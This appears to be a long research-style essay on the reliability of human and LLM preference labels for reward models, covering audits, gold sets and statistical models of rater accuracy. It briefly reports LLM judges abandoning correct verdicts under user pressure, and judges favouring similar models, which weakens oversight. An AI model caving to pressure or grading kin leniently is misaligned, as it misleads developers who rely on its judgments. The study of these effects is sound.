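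The researchers used the PluriHarms data to test whether rewording a prompt changed a person's rating. They compared each person's ratings within three pairs of prompts that they judged to be equivalent. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to another that the researchers considered equivalent. But the second request referred to maximizing power output, and a person who knows little about reactors might take it for ordinary engineering. Explaining both requests and asking again would show whether the person had understood them differently or rated them inconsistently.

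In Ghafouri and colleagues' most cited result, removing the inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators also rated content 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the other half did. Random noise shouldn't lean in one direction, so the researchers argue that a standard noise model can't account for this difference.

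The result shows that a majority label depends heavily on who is counted, but it doesn't show that the filtered labels are better. Someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering for consistency may select strict annotators instead of careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows yet whether this filtering improves a reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't screen for it in advance.

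### Can annotators explain their choices?

An experiment by Wu suggests that asking annotators for their reasons may not reliably tell a preference from a guess. He hired 50 people online to compare 20 pairs of answers each, taken from HH-RLHF. For four of the pairs, the next page labeled the answer the person had *rejected* as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain the choice. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and they first found it with photographs of faces.

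Raters then compared each explanation with both answers:

| What the person wrote | Share of swapped trials |
|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer they had chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer they had rejected | 21% |
| Gave vague praise that could fit either | 35.5% |

Wu takes this as evidence that annotators construct their preferences while labeling. I read the 34.5% differently, since these people remembered what they had liked well enough to describe it.

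The design also makes the swap easy to miss, because the page showed one answer with nothing to compare it to. Some participants may have suspected a glitch and moved on. In an ordinary labeling project, nobody swaps the answers, so the recorded label would be the one the person chose.

The 21% are more troubling because they justified an answer they had turned down moments earlier, citing details that only that answer contained. An explanation given after a choice is therefore weak evidence that the choice reflected a preference. Wu suggests asking annotators to state their criteria before they choose, which would also show where they interpret a word like "helpful" differently.

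LLM judges (language models prompted to compare outputs) are no more reliable at reporting their own choices. Wu tested fifteen, all released by 2025. When he calmly told them that they had picked the other answer, nine of them almost always corrected him. When he instead said he thought the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider, they gave in at a median rate of 91.4%.

### What standard training does with a split vote

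A reward model that gives each answer a single score can show that annotators disagree about a pair only by scoring the two answers closer together. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such models do this. They trained reward models on each dataset and treated a small gap between the scores as a sign that a pair was contested. The single-score models ranked contested pairs above agreed ones with a ROC AUC between 0.40 and 0.49, where guessing gives 0.5. Training on every annotator's vote instead of the majority label made little difference.

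An LLM judge picked a winner about as often when annotators strongly disagreed as when they agreed. On MultiPref, it picked one in 73.1% of the pairs that annotators agreed on and in 76.0% of the pairs where they had strong and opposite preferences. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 64.6% and 65.0%.

Single scores also combine people's views in a way that developers may not expect. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but that the reward model doesn't see, such as who the annotator was. They proved that with hidden context, standard Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the answers:

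$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b)$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of answers, p(a, b) is the share of annotators who prefer a to b, and p(a, a) is one half. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs and a model that can give any score to any answer.

Suppose ten annotators rank a short, a detailed and a rambling answer to a health question from best to worst. Six like brevity and rank them short, detailed, rambling. Four like detail and rank them detailed, rambling, short.

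| Answer | Preferred to short | Preferred to detailed | Preferred to rambling | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | (50%) | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| Detailed | 40% | (50%) | 100% | 0.63 |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | (50%) | 0.30 |

Most annotators prefer the short answer to either alternative, but the detailed one has the highest Borda count. If we fix the rambling answer's score at 0, Bradley–Terry training gives the short answer about 1.24 and the detailed one about 1.54. The model predicts that 58% of people prefer the detailed answer to the short one, but only 40% do. If the data didn't include the rambling answer, the short one would score higher than the detailed one.

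The detailed answer is a defensible choice because nobody ranks it last. But the ranking depends on which other answers are in the dataset, and the six could change it by lying. If they claimed to prefer the rambling answer to the detailed one, the Borda counts would be 0.57 for short, 0.50 for rambling and 0.43 for detailed. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators who want to influence a model therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

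Borda count also ignores how much people care. In one of the paper's examples, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students, who slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which badly hurts the few who need it. The paper proves that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. Giving more weight to intense preferences isn't always better, though, since it can let extremists decide the outcome.

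Siththaranjan and colleagues showed the effect in real data using HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged half the pairs of answers for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an AI system into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 3.7% of these prompts. A model trained on both sets of labels did so on 25.1%.

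Their alternative, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each answer. Ranking answers by the bottom 1% of that range gives a low score to an answer that some annotators would hate. This cut the rate to 13.4% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

### Scoring a reward model on a contested item

Suppose seven of ten annotators prefer answer A to answer B. Three reward models predict that 95%, 70% and 50% of people prefer A. Which model is best depends on the standard:

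| Standard | Predicts 95% | Predicts 70% | Predicts 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Correct | Correct | No pick |
| Distribution of votes (average log penalty, lower is better) | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Tie (distance from 50%) | 45 points | 20 points | 0 points |
| Each person separately | Matches 7 of 10 | Matches 7 of 10 | Matches 5 of 10 on average |

The majority label is the right standard when one response in the pair is better and the dissenting annotators made independent mistakes. When annotators disagree because their tastes differ, an overconfident reward model scores as well against the majority label as an accurate one.

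Predicting the distribution of votes suits a developer who wants to know how a population will react. It needs many votes per pair, because four annotators drawn from an evenly divided population will all agree 12.5% of the time by chance. It also can't distinguish indifference from conflict, since a vote can be 50–50 because nobody cares which answer they get or because half love A and half hate it.

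Models that predict a range of scores could make that distinction, but the evidence so far is modest. Zhang and colleagues' distributional models reached a ROC AUC of 0.58 to 0.65 at spotting contested pairs, better than single scores but too low to rely on for any one pair. A model they trained with Siththaranjan and colleagues' method had only 53.3% pairwise accuracy on MultiPref. Their own version had 66.4%, about the same as the best single-score model (66.3%), so pairwise accuracy doesn't show whether a model has learned where people disagree.

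Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, identify a problem with models that give each answer an average score and a spread. Doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted votes the same, so comparisons alone can't determine the size of the spread. They solve this by also asking whether each answer clears a low bar and a high bar. If 84% of people think it clears the low bar and 50% the high one, the spread is about equal to the distance between the bars. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the spread is about twice that distance. Preference datasets rarely contain such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them with existing reward models and LLM judges. The spread their models learn may therefore partly reflect those scorers instead of people.

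Counting contested pairs as ties makes sense when a benchmark compares AI systems in general, because it avoids penalizing a system for a reasonable policy. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts that their model rated most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge. On 21 of them, the issue was whether to comply or refuse, and the judge preferred the complying answer every time. On six others, one system asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and it lost five times. They recommend removing such prompts from general benchmarks. But the benchmark then doesn't test how systems handle requests on which people disagree, and those may be the ones a developer most needs to get right.

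For a personal assistant, the natural standard is each user's own preference. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which one answer follows a list of points that matter to the person who asked and the other deliberately avoids them. The best model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, picked the answer that follows the list 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic.

That number is hard to interpret because the models didn't see the user's profile in the main test. Their success must come from what most users have in common, or from differences in general quality. Human raters gave the rejected answers 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 on general quality, against 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. All the answers also came from one model, Gemini-3-Flash. A fair test of personalization would compare the same model's accuracy with and without information about the user.

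### Does "pluralism" excuse bad labels?

A developer with careless annotators could describe their errors as a diversity of views. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, criticize the position that every label on a subjective task is equally valid, because some of the variation is always error. Ghafouri and colleagues add that methods for representing diverse preferences assume that annotators have preferences. A reward model personalized to someone who answers at random, for example, learns nothing about that person's preferences.

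But insisting on agreement can also produce bad labels. Kraus and Kroll describe how UCLA researchers wrote detailed rules for rating violence on television and achieved high agreement. Their rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action crime show. The annotators agreed because they followed the same rules, but the rules didn't match what viewers mean by violence.

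Kraus and Kroll argue that how to treat disagreement depends on the task. If annotators count the words in a document, any disagreement is an error. If they identify what a blurry photo shows, some disagreement is reasonable. If they identify sexist language, they draw on their own experience and beliefs. In that case, developers should reduce error with clear instructions, practice rounds and short sessions, then preserve the disagreement that remains. This is sensible, but one preference pair can involve all three kinds of judgment. For example, a long answer may contain a false date, an ambiguous claim and a tone that some people dislike.

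A developer who attributes disagreement to taste should have to show it, and the claim can be tested. If the dissenters' labels reflect taste, they should make the same choices when an item is repeated, reworded or shown with the answers in a different order. Their past choices should also help predict their new ones. If a reward model given an annotator's past choices predicts the new ones no better than a model without them, there is little reason to think the disagreement reflects settled differences between people. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeating a small subset of items would be informative, so cost is a poor reason not to check.

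A label can pass these tests and still be wrong, because annotators can make consistent, predictable mistakes. On questions of safety or law, a developer may have a rule that overrides annotators' opinions. When there is no such mistake or rule and careful annotators still disagree, nobody has to be wrong, and a reward model that confidently favors one side misrepresents what people want.

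## Can experts and second looks supply a gold set?

A gold set is a small set of items whose labels a developer treats as correct, usually after experts have relabeled them or annotators have looked again. Developers use it to estimate how many ordinary labels are wrong and to score a reward model against better labels. A second look works well when there is a specific failure to find, such as an invented citation or a task that an AI system never finished. It helps much less when annotators are comparing two condolence notes, where there may be no such failure.

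### An audit in five steps

1. Draw a random sample of the labeled pairs before looking at any reward model's scores.
2. Ask at least two qualified people to relabel each pair independently. They shouldn't see the original label, because a reviewer who knows it may defer to it or go looking for faults.
3. Adjudicate the pairs on which the reviewers differ, through discussion or a senior reviewer. If careful reviewers still split over taste, values or the meaning of the prompt, mark the pair as contested and don't force a label.
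4. Estimate the error rate, with an interval that shows how far chance could have moved it.
5. Rescore the reward model against the corrected labels.

Suppose reviewers relabel 400 random pairs, find none of them contested, and overturn 60 labels. The estimated error rate e is 15%, and the usual 95% interval is

$$e \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}}$$

or 11.5% to 18.5%, where n is the sample size. This formula fails for small samples with few errors. If reviewers recheck 50 pairs and uphold 49 labels, it gives a lower limit below zero. A better formula, the Wilson interval, gives 0.4% to 10.5%. So 98% agreement on 50 pairs is compatible with one label in ten being wrong.

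Uncertainty about the labels matters when reward models have similar scores. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models built from 40 language models, and all of them scored between 90% and 95% on the chat questions in RewardBench, a popular benchmark. If 3% of the labels for those questions were wrong, the errors could decide which model came first.

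Rescoring can move a model's accuracy up or down. Say the model matched 276 of the 400 original labels (69%), including 25 of the 60 that reviewers overturned. It loses those 25 matches and gains the 35 pairs on which it had gone against a wrong label, so its accuracy rises to 71.5%. In general, correcting the labels changes accuracy by

$$e(2d - 1)$$

where d is the share of wrong labels that the model went against. Here e is 0.15 and d is 35/60, which gives 2.5 points. A model that goes against exactly half of the wrong labels keeps the same score however many there are, and one that has learned the annotators' mistakes loses points.

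The corrected accuracy has an interval of about 4.4 points either way, and halving that interval takes four times as many relabeled pairs. Some statistical methods narrow it with less relabeling by combining a gold set with the ordinary labels.

### What careful adjudication costs

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a gold set of runs by computer-using agents, AI systems that operate websites and applications as a person would. Each label records whether the agent completed its task. Three annotators independently read every screenshot and action in each of 1,128 runs and wrote down their reasons. Pairs of annotators agreed 83.3% of the time, and all three agreed on 75% of runs. Two senior reviewers examined the other 282 and settled them by discussion instead of majority vote. The review also removed 109 runs with quality problems, leaving 1,019.

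The work took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes for each run in the final set, but some errors survived. When reviewers rechecked 373 candidates for a harder subset, they found that 18 (4.8%) had wrong labels, even though three annotators had already judged each run and two senior reviewers had judged many of them. Most of the candidates were runs the annotators had disagreed on, so the error rate across the whole set was probably lower.

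Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, had a harder job because nobody can tell from a screenshot which of two research reports is better. Their benchmark has 331 groups of two to four reports on the same question. Three annotators, each with a PhD or studying for one, ranked the reports in each group independently, then discussed their differences. Agreement was 63% before discussion and about 85% after. The researchers discarded groups on which the annotators couldn't reach a consensus.

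These labels started with two LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, which scored the reports against detailed rubrics. The researchers then dropped groups in which human judgment "diverged completely" from those scores, so the benchmark contains no cases where the judges were badly wrong by human standards. It may therefore overstate the accuracy of reward models that resemble the judges.

Liu and colleagues respond to the charge of circularity in three ways: people verified every label, neither of the two judges is among the 19 models tested, and conventional reward models, which are built differently from the judges, rank in a consistent order across the benchmark's subsets. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the best average (78.9%), is from the same model family as one of the judges, and GPT-4.1, which scored highest on pairs (91.9%), had helped score some of the reports at an early stage.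 GPT-4.1 scored only 60.1% on groups of three, so a connection to the labeling didn't guarantee a high score.

Discarding unresolved items also changes what the gold set measures. If annotators can't agree on 20% of pairs and the developer drops them, a score of 85% applies only to the other 80%. Sun and colleagues kept their difficult runs and reported them separately, which is more informative. The best LLM judge was 89.7% accurate on all the runs but only 69.7% accurate on the 284 hardest.

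### Does discussion find the truth or produce conformity?

Agreement can rise from 63% to 85% because one annotator points out a flaw that the others missed or because two annotators defer to the most confident one, and the final percentage is the same in both cases.

A second panel would help to tell these explanations apart. Suppose two panels of three discuss the same items separately. If each panel adopts the view of one randomly chosen member, the panels will agree as often as two individuals do, which is 63% of the time in this example. If discussion helps people find the better answer, the panels should agree more often. Even a plain majority vote would increase agreement. In the earlier example of equally hard pairs, the majority of three annotators was right 85% of the time, so two panels would agree on about 74.5% of pairs. Discussion that brings out evidence should do better still.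 High agreement wouldn't prove the panels right, though, because they could share a bias.

An easier check is to ask what changed people's minds. Annotators can record their labels and reasons before the discussion, then note why they switched. "The report cites a paper that doesn't exist" is a good reason to change a label because anyone can verify it. "I hadn't thought of it that way" might reflect better judgment or politeness. An adjudicator should treat a pair as contested if nobody can give a verifiable reason and the original disagreement followed people's tastes.

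By this test, discussion is more likely to find the truth about agent runs than about research reports. Reviewers can look for the saved file or the completed purchase in a run's record. With reports, agreement may depend on which qualities the rubric counts. Liu and colleagues examined 52 wrong verdicts by LLM judges and found that the judge had relied on qualities outside the rubric in 63.5% of them. In one case, the judges preferred a report with more recent evidence, while the rubric gave more weight to explaining why one training method beats another. A reader could reasonably agree with the judges in that case.

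### Auditing only the suspicious labels

Relabeling is expensive. Checking only the labels that look wrong finds more errors per hour, but it gives a misleading error rate. Suppose a test set of 1,000 pairs has 100 wrong labels, and a filter flags 100 suspicious pairs, 30 of which are wrong. Applying that 30% to the whole set gives 300 errors, three times the real number. Counting only the 30 confirmed errors gives 3%, which is far too low. To estimate the overall rate correctly, the auditor must also sample the 900 pairs that the filter passed. If 7.8% of those are wrong, the overall rate is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 7.8%, or about 10%.

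Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, audited the 8,552 test pairs in HH-RLHF with a filter of this kind. For each pair, they found the 15 others with the most similar prompts. They then measured the probability that the language model Qwen3.5-9B gave the annotator's choice, before and after it read one of the similar pairs with its label. They flagged the 450 pairs for which these examples changed the probability by an unusual amount in either direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most and judged whether either label was objectively wrong.

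Gemini confirmed 191 errors, including one label that few people would defend. A user who has had a few drinks asks whether he can drive. One reply offers to call him an Uber, and the annotator preferred the other, which suggests that he try driving to see how it goes.

Gemini blamed the flagged label in 31.5% of cases, compared with 18.4% for randomly chosen pairs. The random figure is the better estimate of the error rate, and it implies roughly 1,600 wrong labels in the test set. (The 191 can't be divided by 450 to get a rate, because some of the errors were in the similar pairs and not in the flagged ones.)

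Song and colleagues repeated the arbitration with Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. At least two arbitrators confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38. The researchers then used three other models to choose the preferred answer in each pair: Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma3-12B, and a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained on HH-RLHF.

| Test pairs | Number | How often the three models went against the human label |
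|---|---|---|
| All | 8,548 | 35–39% |
| Flagged, but cleared by Gemini | 275 | 53–61% |
| Errors confirmed by Gemini | 191 | 73–83% |
| Errors confirmed by at least two arbitrators | 118 | 79–91% |
| Errors confirmed by all three | 38 | 87–95% |

The last three rows support the arbitrators less strongly than they appear to, because the models also rejected more than half of the flagged labels that Gemini considered sound (second row). The filter uses Qwen3.5-9B's own probabilities, so it selects labels that Qwen models are likely to dispute. Part of the gap between 37% and 80% therefore comes from the selection, and only the rise from the second row to the third reflects Gemini's verdicts.

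Song and colleagues acknowledge that the models and arbitrators may agree because language models have similar biases. *OSReward* supports this concern. Its strongest LLM judges agreed with one another at a kappa of about 0.71, and their errors, measured against human labels, fell on the same hard runs. A vote among the top three was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge. Agreement among three arbitrators from three companies is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges.

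The arbitrators also differed in strictness. On the same 448 pairs of records, Gemini found a wrong label in 38.4%, Llama in 35.0% and Claude in 25.2%. Any two of them agreed on 60–68% of the pairs. Given how often each found a wrong label, independent verdicts would agree on 53–57%, so the arbitrators' kappa was at most about 0.3. The estimated error rate therefore depends heavily on which arbitrator the auditor picks.

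The audit departed from the five steps in other ways. Gemini saw the human labels and a second pair chosen because it conflicted with the one under review. Gemini's instructions gave harmlessness as an example of a quality to put above helpfulness, but HH-RLHF's annotators judged many of the pairs for helpfulness alone. Some of the "errors" may therefore be labels from annotators who followed their instructions.

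The researchers corrected the test set by reversing 142 labels and deleting another 49 pairs for which Gemini had found both labels wrong. This raised the accuracy of a Qwen model trained on the original data only from 68.45% to 69.18%. The small change is weak evidence that the test set is sound, because the audit dealt with only 191 of an estimated 1,600 wrong labels. In two of the paper's samples, the model disagreed with 55% and 64% of the labels confirmed to be wrong. At those rates, and with 18.4% of labels wrong, correcting every label would raise its accuracy by roughly 2 to 5 points.

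### Can an algorithm estimate the errors?

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated error rates in five datasets without relabeling anything. It used Cleanlab, a program that flags a label if it conflicts strongly with the prediction of a model trained on other items.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and LLMs | 1.4% |
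| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | LLM | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The 39% figure for HH-RLHF is too high to be an error rate. If 39% of labels were wrong and annotators made independent mistakes, two annotators would agree only 52% of the time, but Anthropic's researchers and annotators agreed about 63% of the time. A perfect model would match only 61% of the labels, but ordinary reward models match 67–69%, which they could do only by learning the annotators' mistakes.

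The way the researchers prepared the data may explain the result. They list 321,600 HH-RLHF samples, exactly twice the number of training pairs, which suggests that the program classified each answer separately as good or bad. But an annotator who picks one of two poor answers hasn't called it good. Without the losing answer for comparison, the winner's label will often look wrong, even if the annotator was right.

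Cleanlab's estimate reflects how predictable the labels are, which is related to how correct they are but not the same. The program would flag few labels from an LLM judge that always prefers longer answers, because those are easy to predict, but many from people whose sincere tastes vary. The low figure for UltraFeedback is therefore weak evidence that its labels are better than HH-RLHF's. Pan and colleagues used the estimates to decide how much of the training data their method should ignore, and developers who do this risk discarding minority opinions along with mistakes.

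Processing errors are a better target for automatic checks. Suppose a script reads scores from an LLM judge's written reviews and records some of the 1s as 10s. An auditor who sorts the answers by score and reads the reviews of the top ones will quickly notice that some are scathing. This search can't estimate an error rate, but it can uncover the cause. Fixing the script then corrects every affected label, while relabeling answers one at a time would leave most of those labels wrong.

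### Flipping the labels that a model disputes

A developer can also reverse any label when a model confidently predicts the opposite. Doing this to a test set guarantees that model a better score. If a reward model matches 700 of 1,000 labels and the developer reverses 100 of the other 300, its accuracy rises from 70% to 80% although the model hasn't changed. A developer who edits test labels therefore needs evidence from outside the model being tested.

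Flipping training labels is easier to defend because an untouched test set can show whether it helped. Song and colleagues flipped 2,890 HH-RLHF training labels that Gemini marked as backward, deleted 974 pairs in which it marked both labels as wrong, and retrained Qwen3.5-9B. They used direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model and treats changes in the policy's probabilities as scores.

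Training on the corrected data raised accuracy on the original test labels from 68.45% to 68.96%. A second run on that data, with an earlier version of the training software, reached only 68.55%, so the improvement is about as large as the difference between runs. Accuracy on the 142 reversed test labels rose more, by about 3.6 points averaged over five runs of the final stage of training. But Gemini had decided which labels to reverse in both the training and test data, so this larger gain mostly shows that the model learned Gemini's preferences.

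Their strongest evidence comes from a model trained on the uncorrected data. By the end of training, it agreed with 41% of the labels that Gemini had called wrong, compared with 71% of a clean sample. The model had trained on the disputed labels and still disagreed with most of them, which suggests that they conflict with patterns in the rest of the data. Careless labels could cause that conflict, but so could the sincere choices of someone with unusual tastes. A developer can only tell which by asking people, preferably the original annotators.

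### Planted test questions

Developers can also check annotators while they work by mixing in gold items, which are questions with known answers, and removing annotators who miss too many. With ten gold pairs and a pass mark of eight, someone who clicks at random passes about 5% of the time. An annotator who gets 90% of gold pairs right passes 93% of the time, so the test would also remove 7% of these good annotators. Someone who gets 80% right passes only 68% of the time. More gold pairs would separate these groups better, but developers pay for each answer to a gold pair without getting a new label.

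Planted questions test annotators fairly only if their answers are correct and obvious. They therefore catch inattention and misunderstood instructions but reveal little about how an annotator handles a close call. Annotators may also learn to recognize them and concentrate only when one appears.

The worst gold item to plant is one on which careful people disagree. Suppose 60% of them prefer the shorter of two answers and the developer marks it as correct. The other 40% then fail the question because their taste differs. After enough rounds of removing those who fail, the remaining annotators will agree with one another and with the gold set, and the developer may conclude that the labels have improved.

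## Can statistics estimate accuracy without true labels?

Statistics can sometimes estimate accuracy without true labels, if there are at least three raters and they make their mistakes independently. How often the raters agree with one another then reveals how accurate each one is. A rater can be a person, an LLM judge or the reward model itself. But a reward model learns from annotators and picks up their mistakes, so its mistakes aren't independent of theirs, and statistics alone can't tell a shared mistake from a correct answer.

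### The Dawid–Skene model

The standard method for estimating raters' accuracy without true labels comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979). Its motivating example is medical records, which contain measurement errors that can't be checked against the patient's true response. The model assumes that each item has one true label, which nobody observes (the latent truth), and that each rater has fixed error rates, meaning how often they report each label when a given label is true. It also assumes that, given the true label, raters make mistakes independently of one another.

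If we knew the true labels, we could count each rater's errors. If we knew the error rates, we could work out which labels were probably true. The fitting algorithm, called expectation-maximization, starts from a guess such as the majority vote and alternates between the two:

1. For each preference pair, use the raters' current error rates to calculate the probability that each answer is the true winner.
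2. For each rater, recalculate the error rates, counting every pair in proportion to those probabilities.

Suppose the current estimates put three raters' accuracies at 85%, 79% and 76%. On one pair, the first rater picks answer A and the other two pick B. The odds that the first rater is right are 0.85/0.15, or 5.7 to 1. The combined odds for the other two are (0.79/0.21) × (0.76/0.24), or 11.9 to 1. So B is about twice as likely as A to be the true winner, with a probability of 68%. In step 2, this pair counts as 0.32 of a correct answer for the first rater and 0.68 for each of the others. The algorithm repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing, which Dawid and Skene describe as "slow but sure".

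If the first rater had been 95% accurate, A would have been the more likely winner, with a probability of 61%. So one very accurate rater can outweigh two mediocre ones, which can't happen in a simple majority vote.

Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues (2024), in *SkillAggregation*, applied the method to LLM judges on three tasks, including predicting which of two chatbot answers a user had preferred. It beat majority voting on all three. However, on two of the tasks, including the preference task, they had first used a small number of labeled examples to remove judges that performed close to or below chance, which left the kind of judges for which the method works best.

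The method also needs enough items to estimate the error rates. A judge that scores answers from 1 to 5 has a table of 25 rates, one for each combination of true and reported score. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) combined five LLM judges' scores for 1,600 news summaries. The correlation with human ratings was 0.555 using Dawid–Skene and 0.521 using a plain average. With only 50 summaries, the correlations were 0.529 and 0.526. Across 30 randomly chosen panels of five judges, Dawid–Skene did slightly worse than the plain average at 50 items. Preference pairs require fewer items because each rater has only one or two error rates to estimate.

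### Three raters and no answer key

With preference pairs, we can do the calculation by hand. Suppose three raters label the same pairs, and the developer shuffles the two answers so that the better one is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Each rater picks the better answer with a fixed probability p, wherever it appears on the screen. Let s = 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Raters 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

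$$a_{12} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2) = \frac{1 + s_1 s_2}{2}$$

Now let c₁₂ = 2a₁₂ − 1, which equals s₁s₂. The same holds for the other two combinations of raters, so we have three equations and three unknowns. Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ cancels everything except s₁², and therefore

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}}\right)$$

Say raters 1 and 2 are annotators and rater 3 is the reward model. The annotators agree with each other on 70% of pairs. The reward model agrees with the first annotator on 68% and with the second on 65%. The values of c are then 0.40, 0.36 and 0.30.

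| Rater | s² | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0.40 × 0.36 / 0.30 = 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Annotator 2 | 0.40 × 0.30 / 0.36 = 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Reward model | 0.36 × 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.27 | 0.76 |

The reward model matches the annotators' labels 65–68% of the time but has an estimated accuracy of 76%, because some of its mismatches are the annotators' mistakes. If the two annotators are equally accurate, the formula reduces to the earlier conversion from observed to true accuracy.

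The estimates are noisier than a direct check against an answer key. With 400 pairs, chance could move the first annotator's estimate by about 6.5 points in either direction, compared with about 3.5 points for a direct check of the same pairs.

The formula also assumes that raters don't favor one side of the screen. Two raters who both lean toward the left-hand answer will agree more often than their accuracy would explain, even if the answers are shuffled.

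### When the reward model copies an annotator

Suppose two annotators and a reward model are each right 75% of the time. On a random half of the pairs, the reward model gives the same answer as annotator 1, and on the rest it judges independently. Independent raters who are 75% accurate agree on 62.5% of pairs, so the reward model agrees with annotator 1 on 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 81.25% of pairs.

| Rater | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
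|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0.75 | 0.895 |
| Reward model | 0.75 | 0.895 |
| Annotator 2 | 0.75 | 0.658 |

The formula counts the extra agreement between annotator 1 and the reward model as evidence that both are accurate. Their disagreements with annotator 2 then lower the estimated accuracy of annotator 2, the only rater whose judgments are fully independent. More data would not help, because the estimates converge to these values as the number of pairs grows.

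The developer could not tell from the three agreement rates that anything is wrong, because the three accuracies in the right-hand column fit them exactly. A fourth rater would make a check possible, because if all four are independent, c₁₂c₃₄, c₁₃c₂₄ and c₁₄c₂₃ all equal s₁s₂s₃s₄. With another independent annotator of 75% accuracy in the example, the product that pairs annotator 1 with the reward model is 0.156, while the other two are 0.0625. This mismatch shows that some of the raters are not independent. But the check only detects uneven dependence. If all four raters share a bias equally, the three products can still match.

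### Do reward models and LLM judges make the same mistakes?

A reward model fitted to many labels averages out the annotators' random errors but keeps their shared tendencies, such as a preference for long answers. It will therefore be wrong on many of the same pairs as the annotators, much as if it had copied one annotator's votes.

New annotators may not restore independence. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models did almost as well on labelers they hadn't been trained on, so new labelers may well have the same biases.

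LLM judges also tend to make the same mistakes as one another, although they seem like better candidates for the third rater because they weren't trained on the same annotators' labels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both had answered incorrectly.

| Source of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
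|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

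Part of this agreement comes from the questions. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that give the correct answer will count as making the same mistake. The cause matters when judging whether models reason similarly, but it matters little for Dawid–Skene, whose assumption fails either way.

Kim and colleagues also tested something closer to a preference label. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions and compared the ratings with their own. For typical models from different companies, the gaps between model and human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates how much error the models share, because every gap is measured against the same human rating. If the human rated a résumé too low, every model appears to have rated it too high.

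Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity between models with a version of kappa that counts only agreement beyond what independent models of the same accuracy would reach. They grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared only models from different developers. The more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

In the same study, nine LLM judges graded other models' written answers to exam questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. The effect shrank but remained after adjusting for the graded models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41%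 and the Llama model 51%.

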